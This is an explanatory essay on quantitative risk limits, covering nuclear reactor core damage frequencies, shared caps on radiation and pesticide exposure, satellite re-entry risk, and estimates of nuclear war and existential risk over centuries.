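Suppose a reactor has a normal core damage frequency of 4 in 100,000 per year, which rises to 8 in 100,000 when one emergency diesel generator is out of service. The operator wants to extend the completion time from three days to seven. A seven-day outage adds

(0.00008 − 0.00004) × 7/365 = 0.00000077

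or 0.77 in a million, so it passes. A 14-day outage would add 1.5 in a million and fail. The longest outage that would pass is about nine days.

The licence does not normally limit how often the generator may be out of service, so the limit per outage doesn't limit the risk per year. Permanent extensions therefore also have to meet the limits in Regulatory Guide 1.174. If the generator is out four times a year for the full time allowed, the risk added per year rises from 1.3 in a million under the three-day limit to 3.1 in a million under the seven-day limit. This increase of about 1.8 in a million is in the middle band of the table, so the operator must show that the plant's total risk is below 1 in 10,000, which it is in this example.

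An appendix to the NRC's guide explains which of these figures to add together. Operators add the yearly risks from all the completion times they want to change, but not the limits on single outages, because each describes a separate event. They also have to model the combination when two pieces of equipment could be out at once. The yearly sum is a forecast based on how often outages have happened in the past, so if the generator starts to fail twice as often after the approval, the yearly risk from its outages doubles even though no single outage exceeds its limit.

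For a one-off extension, the guide allows ten times as much, or 1 in 100,000, if the operator takes effective measures to reduce the risk in the meantime. The NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021) announced a newer edition of the guide.

### Completion times that change with the risk

Fixed completion times don't depend on what else is broken. Under a newer programme, which the NRC approves plant by plant, operators calculate a *risk-informed completion time* from the plant's actual condition. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade association, developed the method from existing industry guidance for maintenance. That guidance calls for special precautions once an outage adds more than 1 in a million to the probability of core damage, and sets an upper limit of 1 in 100,000 on the increase.

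With only the diesel generator out of service, the example reactor would take about 91 days to reach a risk of 1 in 100,000, but the programme limits the outage to 30 days. If a pump were also out from the start, raising the core damage frequency to 50 in 100,000, the operator would have about eight days. A fixed limit on the generator alone would be the same with or without the pump.

The programme is more responsive to danger than a fixed limit, but it allows a larger risk in each outage. Ten outages in one year that each used the full 1 in 100,000 would add 1 in 10,000, as much as the working figure for the whole plant. To guard against this, the operator periodically compares the accumulated risk with the limits for permanent changes, though only after the reactor has already run the risk.

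Under a procedure that the NRC (2026) issued on 30 April, its inspectors also rate an operator's failure to assess maintenance risk by the extra probability of core damage during the outage, instead of the change in yearly frequency. This measure suits a short period of high risk, which would barely show in a yearly average.

### From one reactor to 440

About 440 power reactors operate worldwide. If each had a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, the expected number of core-damage accidents would be 0.044 a year. The chance of at least one would be 4.3% in any year and 36% over ten years.

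| Core damage frequency per reactor-year | Chance of an accident somewhere in a year | Chance in ten years | Average gap between accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.04% | 0.4% | 2,270 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4% | 4.3% | 227 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.3% | 36% | 23 years |
| 1 in 5,000 | 8.4% | 59% | 11 years |

Nobody has set a limit on any of the figures in the last three columns. Each national regulator judges its own plants, and the US figure has no legal force elsewhere. If the world built three times as many reactors to the same standard, the chance of core damage somewhere in a decade would rise from 36% to 73%, though every plant would still meet the standard. Radiation dose limits partly address this problem by capping what one person may receive from several sources together, but they do not cap the chance of an accident.

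Most plants have calculated core damage frequencies well below 1 in 10,000 a year. Japanese utilities, for example, now report roughly 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 a year for their operating reactors. If the whole fleet were that safe, the world could expect centuries between core damage accidents.

### What the accident record shows

The world's power reactors have accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Three well-known accidents damaged reactor cores in that time: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where three reactors melted down. People survive such accidents, so the record isn't missing events that no one was left to count, a gap that worries some researchers who study extinction.

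If the average risk of an accident had been 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the expected number would have been two and the chance of three or more would have been 32%, so the record is consistent with the NRC's working figure. If the average had been 1 in 100,000, the chance of three or more would have been only about 1 in 870. The average over the industry's history was almost certainly worse than that, so any claim that today's reactors are that safe has to rest on improvements made since the accidents.

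The estimate is also imprecise because it rests on so few events. Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years give a 95% range of about 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 32,000 per reactor-year. Within that range, the result depends heavily on what one counts.

| What counts as an event | Number | Rate per reactor-year | Expected in ten years with 440 reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents on the scale of Chernobyl and Fukushima | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 |
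| The same, plus Three Mile Island | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 0.7 |
| Every reactor damaged in those three accidents | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 1.1 |
| The three accidents, plus partial melting at Fermi 1 (1966) and Saint-Laurent (1969 and 1980) | 6 | 1 in 3,300 | 1.3 |

Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence (2012), in *Global risk of radioactive fallout after major nuclear reactor accidents*, counted four reactor meltdowns in 14,500 reactor-years, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. This gives a rate of 1 in 3,625 reactor-years, which they rounded down to 1 in 5,000. That rate would mean a major accident about every 11 years worldwide. They excluded Three Mile Island because it was not severe enough.

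Counting the three Fukushima reactors separately is reasonable for predicting how many reactors will melt, but it overstates how often accidents will happen, because one tsunami disabled the power and cooling of all three. Counting Fukushima as one accident lowers the rate in the data to 1 in 7,250, or about one accident every 16 years.

*How safe is nuclear power?* (Rose and Sweeting, 2016) reached a similar rate, 1 core-melt accident per 3,704 reactor-years, and concluded that more than one such accident could occur within the next decade. Rose and Sweeting also tested whether the industry had become safer with experience, and found little or no learning, depending on which list of accidents they used. They used lists compiled by a newspaper and an academic because the International Atomic Energy Agency did not publish a complete one.

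In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016) instead studied accidents that cost at least $20 million, which are common enough to show a trend. The rate per reactor had fallen since the 1970s, with a sharp drop after Chernobyl, and had levelled off at about 0.003 a year, or just over one such accident a year worldwide. But Fukushima alone accounted for 60% of the total cost of the 174 accidents in their data. Fewer small accidents therefore do not guarantee fewer disasters. The two 2016 studies can both be right about the events they counted.

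### Does the industry learn from each accident?

An average over the whole record gives the same weight to a reactor-year in 1970 as to one in 2025. Engineers changed reactor designs, training and emergency equipment after each of the three accidents, so the average may overstate the present risk. Two of the accidents happened in the first 4,000 or so reactor-years, up to and including Chernobyl, and one has happened in the roughly 16,000 since. This looks like an improvement from 1 accident in 2,000 reactor-years to 1 in 16,000.

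The evidence for learning is weaker than those rates suggest. Even if the risk had never changed, there was a 10% chance that at least two of the three accidents would fall in the first fifth of the record. The comparison also splits the record just after an accident, which makes the early period look worse. Learning is plausible on engineering grounds, but three accidents are too few to measure it.

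Giving recent years more weight can also raise the estimated risk. In *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2014) rejected methods that treat each year's accidents as independent of the last. Their model let the underlying risk drift over time, and Fukushima raised its estimate of the risk of a meltdown in the following year about tenfold. An analyst who discounted the old accidents in 2010 would have estimated a very low risk, then had to raise the estimate sharply a year later.

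Calculated frequencies leave out risks that nobody has analysed, and the size of these risks is therefore hard to judge. The NRC calls this *completeness uncertainty* and gives the influence of an organisation's performance as an example. Such omissions could partly explain why past accidents were more frequent than 1 in 100,000 reactor-years. Operating experience cannot show whether the new estimates are better, because by the rule of three it would take 300,000 reactor-years without an accident to confirm a rate of 1 in 100,000, or nearly 700 years at the present size of the fleet.

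### Changes to the rules in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations within 18 months and to weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. The order also set a goal of raising US nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. In November 2025 a British government taskforce recommended a single commission for nuclear regulation and a more proportionate approach to risk.

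A US rulemaking on alternative criteria for emergency cooling would let operators use less demanding assumptions to analyse pipe breaks above a certain size, which are much rarer than smaller ones. The NRC's *Plant-Specific Applicability of the Transition Break Size* describes how an operator can show that the NRC's general figure for that size applies to its own plant.

If the United States reached 400 gigawatts with reactors of the present average size, it would have about 375 of them instead of about 94. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per reactor per year, the chance of core damage somewhere in the country over ten years would rise from 9% to 31%. Under a limit that applies to each reactor, smaller reactors would raise it further. Ten 100-megawatt units could together have ten times the core damage frequency of one 1,000-megawatt unit and still comply, although each would contain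 much less radioactive material. A limit per unit of electricity generated would remove this difference, but the total risk would still grow with the amount generated.

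## One limit divided among many sources

Each nuclear plant has its own risk figure, so the total risk grows with the number of plants. Some regulators have instead tried to cap the combined total from many independent companies. They have to decide what to add up, who keeps track of the total, how to divide the allowance and what to do when it runs out.

### Radiation from several sources

Most countries base their radiation rules on the advice of the ICRP, an independent scientific body. Its current advice, *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection*, measures doses in *sieverts*, a unit that accounts for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches. The ICRP assumes that the risk of cancer and heritable damage rises in proportion to the dose, by about 5% per sievert, even at low doses. On that assumption, one millisievert (mSv, a thousandth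 of a sievert) adds a risk of about 1 in 20,000 whatever its source and however much the person has already received, so regulators can add up doses.

The ICRP's limit applies to the total dose a person receives from all regulated sources, and for members of the public it is 1 mSv a year. Someone who received that dose every year for 80 years would have an added risk of about 0.4%. The limit excludes patients' medical doses and natural background radiation, which averages about 2.4 mSv a year worldwide. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, leaves out exposures that nobody can control, such as cosmic rays at ground level and the radioactive potassium in the human body.

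No authority keeps a running total of each citizen's dose, so regulators give each source a *dose constraint* below the limit, and the operator must show that its plans keep even the most exposed neighbours under it. The usual constraint is 0.3 mSv a year. Three sources at that level would give a neighbour 0.9 mSv, and four would give 1.2 mSv, which is over the 1 mSv limit. The method therefore works as long as no more than three large sources expose the same people, which is true in most places. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported that the ICRP was at one point moving towards a constraint of 1 mSv per source, which would have allowed two sources to give the same person twice the limit.

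The ICRP advises regulators to reject any plan that would exceed the constraint. If an approved source later exceeds it, they should find out why, but need not take further action for that reason alone. The IAEA adds that operators should go below the constraint wherever that is reasonable, rather than treat it as a target. This principle is known as ALARA, for "as low as reasonably achievable".

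### The American version

The United States also uses a figure of 1 mSv a year but applies it to each licensee separately. The limit covers the public's dose "from the licensed operation", according to eCFR's *Dose limits for individual members of the public*, the online text of the federal rule. Two licensees could therefore give the same neighbour a total of 2 mSv and both comply. A licensee may also apply to operate at up to 5 mSv. However, the Environmental Protection Agency limits the combined whole-body dose from the entire uranium fuel cycle, including power reactors, to 0.25 mSv a year, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires its licensees to comply.

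In July 2026 the NRC proposed the largest revision of these rules since 1991. The NRC (2026) announced that existing dose limits would stay. An executive order had told it to reconsider the assumption that risk is proportional to dose, but it found too little evidence for a threshold below which radiation is safe. The proposal would still loosen several of the rules that keep doses below the limit. Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026), in *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework*, list the main changes:

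- The constraint on radioactive emissions would rise from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv a year. At the present figure, ten licensees could expose the same person without exceeding 1 mSv. At the new one, only four could.
- Licensees could apply for public limits above 5 mSv, case by case.
- Licensees would report an unplanned breach of the public limit only if the dose over five years exceeded 5 mSv. A neighbour could receive 4 mSv in one year, four times the limit, without a report.
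- ALARA would disappear. One acceptable approach would be to ignore projected public doses below 0.25 mSv and to compare the costs and benefits of further protection above that level.

The last change would create a de minimis rule for each licensee, which would not have to analyse doses below 0.25 mSv. Five licensees could each give the same person 0.24 mSv, and together exceed the limit, without any of them having to do so. Above 0.25 mSv, the suggested test uses a value of $5,200 (in 2014 dollars) for each *person-rem* averted (0.01 sievert to one person). At the ICRP's risk figure, this is about $10 million per case of serious harm avoided.

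The NRC expects little to change in practice. It told reporters that industry habits and the remaining rules would keep doses far below the limits, according to KIRO 7's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety practice*. High-radiation areas are also expensive to work in, which gives companies a reason to keep workers' doses down. They have much less financial reason to limit the public's dose, because a neighbour's exposure does not slow anyone's work. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, singled out the emissions change as one that could raise permissible doses.

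### Workers and astronauts

American employers monitor the radiation dose of any worker likely to receive more than a tenth of the annual limit of 50 mSv, and must subtract from that limit any dose the worker has already received that year in other jobs. A welder who has received 30 mSv at one plant may therefore receive only 20 mSv at another that year. The NRC's proposal would let a worker receive up to 100 mSv in one year if the total over five years stayed within 250 mSv.

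NASA sets one radiation limit for an astronaut's whole career. Its older standard allowed at most a 3% risk of death from radiation-induced cancer, and planners had to be 95% confident of staying below that. The permitted dose therefore depended on age and sex, which affect the risk from a given dose. NASA's *Radiation Protection Technical Brief* (2023) gives the present limit, 600 mSv for everyone. At the ICRP's risk estimate of 5% per sievert, 600 mSv also comes to 3%. According to the National Academies' *Space Radiation and Astronaut Health* (2021), NASA derived its dose limit from the average risk to a 35-year-old.

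A single dose limit is easier to administer, since flight planners only have to add up doses. But it gives a 60-year-old the same limit as a younger colleague, even though the 60-year-old has fewer years left in which to develop cancer. It also rules out some missions. Measurements by the Curiosity rover suggest that a return trip to Mars would give a dose of about 1 sievert, so NASA would need a faster trip, better shielding or an exception.

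All these limits apply to each person's dose, so they do not cap the number of people harmed. If 100 million people each receive 0.01 mSv, the ICRP's risk figure implies about 50 cases of serious harm, though the ICRP advises against such calculations because the risk from very small doses is too uncertain to add up over large populations. The American rule does let the NRC limit the collective dose by restricting the total radioactivity a licensee releases.

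### The risk cup

The US Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 caps the total exposure to each pesticide. The EPA may allow residues on food only if it finds a reasonable certainty that people's combined exposure will do no harm. The agency counts exposure from food, drinking water and use around the home, but not exposure at work, such as the doses farm workers receive while spraying.

The EPA normally starts from the highest dose that did no harm in animal tests. It divides this by 10 in case people are more sensitive than the animals, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others. The act added a third factor of 10 to protect children, which the agency may reduce if it has good enough data. With all three factors, if animals tolerated 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight a day, the allowance would be 0.001 milligrams. Officials call this allowance the *risk cup*.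 If food already used 60% of it, drinking water 15% and lawn treatments 20%, using the pesticide on a new crop that needed another 8% would exceed the limit, even though 8% is a small share by itself.

The act does not specify how to divide the cup between uses. Manufacturers have mostly done this themselves, by offering to give up some uses to keep others. In June 2000 the makers of chlorpyrifos, then one of the most widely used insecticides in American homes, agreed to end its use on tomatoes and almost all household uses. The EPA also cut the permitted residue on apples from 1.5 parts per million to 0.01. The manufacturers kept most of their agricultural market.

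The remaining uses led to a long legal dispute. In 2021 a federal appeals court ordered the EPA to act on them, and the agency revoked every permitted residue. In 2023 another appeals court overturned that decision because the EPA had not properly considered keeping the uses on 11 crops, which the agency itself had said might together be safe. In December 2024 the agency proposed to keep those 11 and revoke the rest. When the total exceeds the limit, almost any single use can be defended on the grounds that it would fit if the others stopped, so a limit on the total cannot determine which uses should end.

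The act also requires the EPA to consider the combined effect of all pesticides that harm the body in the same way. Chlorpyrifos is an organophosphate, one of a group of chemicals that block an enzyme the nerves need. To add up their effects, the agency converted doses of each chemical into doses of methamidophos, another member of the group, that would have the same effect. Several manufacturers shared one limit, and each would have preferred the others to withdraw. The EPA avoided much of this conflict by first assessing and restricting the chemicals individually. It finished assessing the group in 2006 and found that the remaining uses met the standard.

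The total allowed depends on which chemicals the agency groups together. Another family of insecticides, the N-methyl carbamates, blocks the same enzyme, but the EPA assessed them separately because their effect wears off much faster. That reason is pharmacologically sound, but it leaves two separate limits for chemicals that act on the same enzyme. A child who received 70% of the allowance for each group would be within both limits.

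### From a national death toll to a local limit

Dutch engineers worked out a method for limiting the number of people killed across a whole country. In *Acceptable risk as a basis for design* (1998), Vrijling, van Hengel and Houben start from the yearly death toll that a country would accept from one type of activity:

E + k × σ ≤ 100 × β

E is the expected number of deaths a year nationwide, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the toll varies from year to year. The weight on that variation, k, is set at 3. The policy factor β runs from 0.01, for risks that people neither choose nor benefit from, to 100, for risks they seek out, such as mountaineering. The constant 100 in the formula is scaled to the Netherlands. Because the formula counts variation, one accident that kills 100 people uses up more of the allowance than 100 accidents that kill one each.

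The next step divides the national allowance among N installations, such as chemical plants, whose accidents are independent. At each one, the yearly chance of an accident that kills x people or more may be at most

C / x², where C = [100 × β / (k × √N)]²

The formula comes from setting three times the installations' combined standard deviation equal to 100 × β. An installation with a chance of C / x² of killing x people has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of about C / x² × x², or C. The variances of independent installations add, so N of them have a combined standard deviation of √(N × C). The calculation leaves out E, which is small when accidents are rare and kill many people.

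With β = 0.03 and 1,000 installations, C is [3 / (3 × 31.6)]², or 0.001. Each installation may then have at most a 1 in 10 million chance a year of an accident that kills 100 people. These values give the same limit that the Dutch government already used for hazardous plants.

| Number of installations | C | Allowed yearly chance of a 100-death accident at each | Chance somewhere in the country |
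|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 |

The national chance stays the same because the local limit tightens as installations multiply.

The method has two weaknesses. First, every new plant tightens the limit for all the existing ones. If the number rises from 1,000 to 1,100, a plant that was at its limit must cut its risk by 9%, which could be expensive or impossible. A government could avoid this by choosing N in advance, much as aviation regulators assume about 100 catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft, but it would then have to reject any plant beyond that number. Second, the formula assumes that accidents are independent. If a common cause could strike all 1,000 plants at once, the plants' standard deviations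 would add directly, and C would have to be a thousand times smaller.

In practice, the Dutch government kept C fixed instead of recalculating it as plants opened and closed. Under a 2004 decree, the limit was a guide value that local authorities could exceed if they gave their reasons. Each municipality considered the risk from its own plants, and none was responsible for the national total.

### Rockets and satellites that fall back to Earth

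The usual American limit for an object falling from orbit is 1 in 10,000, meaning at most 0.0001 expected deaths or serious injuries on the ground per re-entry. The limit is the same however many objects fall. If every re-entry were exactly at the limit, 100 re-entries a year would cause about one expected casualty a century. A constellation of 30,000 satellites that each lasted five years would produce 6,000 re-entries a year, causing 0.6 expected casualties a year.

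Byers and colleagues (2022), in *Unnecessary risks created by uncontrolled rocket reentries*, estimated that rocket stages abandoned in orbit together had a roughly 10% chance of causing at least one casualty within a decade as they fell. Most of that risk fell on people in the Global South. Stages in low-inclination orbits stay near the equator, so the latitudes of Jakarta, Mexico City and Lagos faced at least three times the risk of those of New York, Beijing and Moscow. Governments also waived the limit, as the US Air Force did for 37 of its 66 launches between 2011 and 2018 because it judged compliant rockets too expensive.

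In its 2023 report to Congress, the FAA made a similar calculation for satellites. If the large constellations planned at the time were launched and parts of the satellites survived re-entry, the FAA expected 0.6 casualties a year by 2035, or about one every two years. More than 85% of this risk came from Starlink, SpaceX's internet satellites. SpaceX called the analysis preposterous and said its satellites burned up completely. It later acknowledged that a 2.5 kg piece of one had landed on a farm in Saskatchewan.

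One fragment does not prove the FAA right, but the dispute shows how much of the total depends on whether Starlink satellites burn up completely. If they did, the expected number of casualties would fall below 0.1 a year. If they do not, thousands of re-entries share the same design flaw, and testing any one of them against the limit of 1 in 10,000 would hardly reveal it.

### What a shared limit needs

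A shared limit needs a common unit so that contributions from different sources count toward the same total. Radiation doses can be converted to sieverts, and pesticide doses to equivalent doses of methamidophos, but each conversion depends on a scientific assumption that companies have reason to dispute.

Dividing a limit also requires a known list of sources, because otherwise a regulator can only guess how many shares to create. Radiation regulators have a list because operators need a licence. The EPA had to build its own, and the 1996 act gave it ten years to reassess about 9,700 existing residue limits.

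Re-entry of space objects comes close to meeting both conditions, a common unit of risk and a list of sources. Risk can be measured in expected casualties, and governments track most large objects in orbit. But no authority can refuse a launch because earlier launches have used up the total allowed risk. Each country licenses its own operators, and many of the people at risk live in countries that license none of them. The Dutch met both conditions but left the decision to local authorities, which could exceed the limit.

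The EPA could refuse new sources and could also take back shares of the allowance from existing ones. It did this with chlorpyrifos, which had been on the market for decades before the allowance existed. An authority without the power to take back shares has to accept the total risk from existing sources, however high it is.

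## Estimates of existential risk over centuries

Regulators can limit the risks from radiation and falling satellites partly because people survive these hazards and can count the harm. An *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, could happen only once, so there are no past cases to count. Researchers have used humanity's long survival to estimate an upper bound on the risk from natural causes, and models of crises and false alarms to estimate the risk of nuclear war. For most other risks, they rely on judgement.

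### Two thousand centuries of survival

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years to put an upper limit on the natural risk of extinction. A species with a constant extinction risk of 1 in 87,000 a year would have a 10% chance of surviving that long, and at 1 in 14,000 the chance would be about one in a million. The researchers concluded that the natural risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000.

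The bounds are tighter for anyone who counts from older fossils or from the origin of the genus *Homo*.

| Length of survival | Probable upper bound, per year | Per century | Near-certain upper bound, per year | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 0.11% | 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% |
| 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 0.07% | 1 in 23,000 | 0.4% |
| 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 140,000 | 0.07% |

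The true risk may be much lower than any of these figures. The method's main advantage is that it covers every natural cause, including those nobody has identified, which a sum of separate estimates for asteroids and volcanoes would miss. Other evidence is consistent with its estimates. Asteroids at least 5 km across strike about once in 6 million years. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres may happen as often as once in 17,000 years, but humans have lived through them. The largest of the past 2 million years happened 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

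Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested whether the anthropic shadow, the bias from having survived, undermines their result. If the ability to study the past arises through a single chance step, the bounds rise by less than a factor of two, however slow that step usually is. The bias becomes severe only if a species needs a very long and almost fixed time to gain that ability, which they find implausible.

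The bounds apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen since early humans lived, so they exclude nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI.

### One in six this century

The best-known estimate for all causes together comes from *The Precipice* (2020) by Toby Ord, a philosopher and co-author of the natural-risk study. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. According to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), his figure for AI alone was 1 in 10. If the other causes are independent of AI, their combined risk is about 1 in 14. He put natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century, and the risk from existing human-made threats, such as nuclear weapons and climate change, at about 30 times that. Almost all of the 1 in 6 therefore comes from new or future technologies.

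Ord argues that the risk keeps rising because humanity's power is growing faster than its wisdom, and writes that "this situation is unsustainable". If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century, the chance of survival would fall below one half before the end of the fourth century. It would be (5/6)^5, or 40%, after five centuries and 16% after ten.

Compounding the figure probably overstates the danger, because the 1 in 6 is an average over Ord's uncertainty about the level of risk. If the risk is equally likely to be zero in every century or 1 in 3 in every century, the average for the first century is still 1 in 6, but the chance of surviving five centuries is 57%. Much of Ord's figure also comes from the arrival of advanced AI, which may be a one-time danger.

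Other estimates for the century are similar, but they do not all measure the same thing. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) mentions an estimate of nearly 1 in 5 from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It also mentions an estimate of 1 in 2, but this is for the collapse of civilisation, from which people might recover.

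### Nuclear war as a yearly hazard

Nuclear war is the human-made danger for which researchers have done the most to estimate a yearly probability. Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, searched for estimates of how often nuclear deterrence fails and found none, so he made his own in 2008. He considered only one path to war, a crisis over Cuba. His course handout, Stanford University's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, explains the steps:

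- Three events in 50 years could have started such a crisis, or 6% a year.
- One of the three did start one, which gives a 2% chance of a crisis each year.
- A crisis leads to the first use of a nuclear weapon 10% to 50% of the time.
- First use then leads to full-scale war. Hellman's final range implies that he put this at 10% to 50% as well.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives a 0.02% to 0.5% risk of war a year. Hellman treats this as a lower bound because it leaves out every other path to war.

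Estimates of the chance that a crisis leads to nuclear use depend on judgement. President Kennedy put the odds of war in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis between 1 in 3 and even, while his adviser McGeorge Bundy put them at 1 in 100. Hellman gave less weight to the optimists because neither man knew that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet forces on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons.

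A later chapter by Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, covers all paths to war and estimates the risk at about 1% a year, with a range from a third of a percent to 3%. He reasons that 10% a year is too high, because the world has survived 66 years of deterrence, and that 0.1% is too low. At 0.1%, the world could expect to last about a thousand years and go through some fifteen crises like that of 1962, at least one of which he thinks would probably end in war. That conclusion depends on the odds per crisis, since the chance of war in fifteen crises is over 99% with Kennedy's lower figure of 1 in 3 but 14% with Bundy's figure.

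Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modelled a different path, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and fires back. The preprint multiplies the rate of false alarms by the chance that an alarm reaches the country's leader and the chance that the leader then orders a launch. From 1977 to 1983, American warning centres held between 43 and 255 low-level conferences a year about possible attacks, and either none or two a year at the next level up. The model assumes that a launch is more likely during a crisis. Across 10,000 runs with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, the median risk was 0.9% a year and the mean was 2%. If leaders would never launch outside a crisis, the median falls to 0.3% and the mean to 1%.

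| Estimate | Yearly risk | Chance of war in a century at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008, Cuban crises only | 0.02% to 0.5% | 2% to 39% |
| Hellman, later, all causes | 0.33% to 3% | 28% to 95% |
| Barrett and colleagues, false alarms at any time | 0.02% to 7% | 2% to 99.9% |
| Barrett and colleagues, false alarms in crises only | 0.001% to 5% | 0.1% to 99.4% |

The ranges are wide mainly because leaders have faced too few such decisions to show how often one would launch. Barrett and colleagues knew of one case in which a leader explicitly considered an immediate nuclear response to a warning, when a Norwegian research rocket alarmed Russia in 1995. Under Laplace's rule, which is close to their method, one such case without a launch implies a 1 in 3 chance of a launch the next time. They acknowledge that their method is better at giving a range than a best estimate.

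The model is more useful for comparing precautions. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to identify a false alarm, and the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. At a constant annual rate, that would cut the chance of war over a century from 60% to 26%.

James Scouras, an analyst at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, calls projections of nuclear risk over a decade or more "inherently suspect" because the world changes too fast. This is a good objection to the last column of the table. Hellman agrees that the risk varies, and thinks the worst month of the 1962 crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. He uses a constant rate because nobody can predict when the next such month will come.

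A nuclear war would also not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider a case in which 1 nuclear war in 1,000 causes extinction. With Hellman's figure of a 1% chance of nuclear war a year, the risk of extinction from nuclear war would be 1 in 100,000 a year, or about 0.1% a century. This is far below Ord's 1 in 6, but close to the upper bound for all natural causes combined.

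### What it takes to survive indefinitely

If the risk per century never falls below some fixed level above zero, catastrophe is certain in the long run. It can be certain even if the risk keeps falling. Suppose the risks in successive centuries, each given survival until then, are p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, all below 100%. The chance of surviving every century is (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) and so on, which is above zero only if the risks have a finite sum.

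The chance of surviving a century with risk p is 1 − p, which is never larger than exp(−p). The chance of surviving every century is therefore at most exp(−sum), which falls to zero if the sum of the risks grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the risks after some century add up to less than one half, so the chance of a catastrophe after that century is also less than one half. The chance of surviving the finite number of centuries before then is above zero, so the chance of surviving them all is too.

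A risk that starts at 10% and halves each century adds up to 20% over all centuries. A risk of 10% divided by the number of the century (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on) also falls towards zero, but its sum grows without limit.

| Centuries | Cumulative risk if the risk stays at 10% | If it falls as 10%/k in century k | If it halves each century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% | 18.7% |
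| 100 | over 99.99% | 41% | 18.7% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 53% | 18.7% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 76% | 18.7% |

Humanity cannot last forever, since the Earth will eventually become uninhabitable, but the same reasoning gives a risk budget for any long period. A 90% chance of surviving a million years allows a total hazard of 0.105, or an average risk of about 1 in 95,000 per century. If the risk this century is 1 in 6, its hazard is 0.18, which exceeds the budget for the whole million years.

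### Does a high risk make safety work less valuable?

Many people who worry about existential risk argue that reducing it is overwhelmingly important because so many future lives are at stake. David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* argues that high risk weakens this case, because if humanity is likely to perish soon anyway, preventing a catastrophe this century would save far fewer future lives.

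In the simplest version of the argument, every century that humanity survives has the same value v, and every century carries the same risk r. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to survive 1/r centuries in total, counting this one. Lowering this century's risk by an amount d is therefore worth d × v / r. Lowering it by one percentage point is worth as much as one century if r is 1%, but only 6% of a century if r is 1 in 6. Cutting the risk by a tenth of its current level is worth 0.1 × v whatever the risk is, because r cancels, and removing it entirely is worth only v.

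Thorstad thinks the best solution is the *time of perils* hypothesis, which holds that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. The table shows how much depends on this hypothesis. In each row, this century's risk is cut by a tenth, from 16.7% to 15%.

| Later risk | Value of the cut, in centuries |
|---|---|
| 1 in 6 per century for ever | 0.1 |
| 1 in 6 for 50 centuries, then 1 in 10,000 | 0.12 |
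| 1 in 6 for 20 centuries, then 1 in 10,000 | 5 |
| 1 in 6 for 5 centuries, then 1 in 100 | 0.9 |
| 1 in 6 for 5 centuries, then 1 in 10,000 | 80 |

The hypothesis requires the dangerous period to be short and the risk afterwards to be very low. The fossil record supports the claim that risk has risen, since a risk of 1 in 6 today would be far above the natural level, but it provides no evidence that the risk will fall again. Thorstad concludes that the hypothesis is not well supported, though he allows that reducing the risk may still be valuable.

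His opponents can reply that the hypothesis matters even if it is improbable. Someone who gives the last row a 10% chance, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 1 in 6 forever, should value the cut at about 8 centuries, 80 times more than if they ruled the hypothesis out. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving a billion years.

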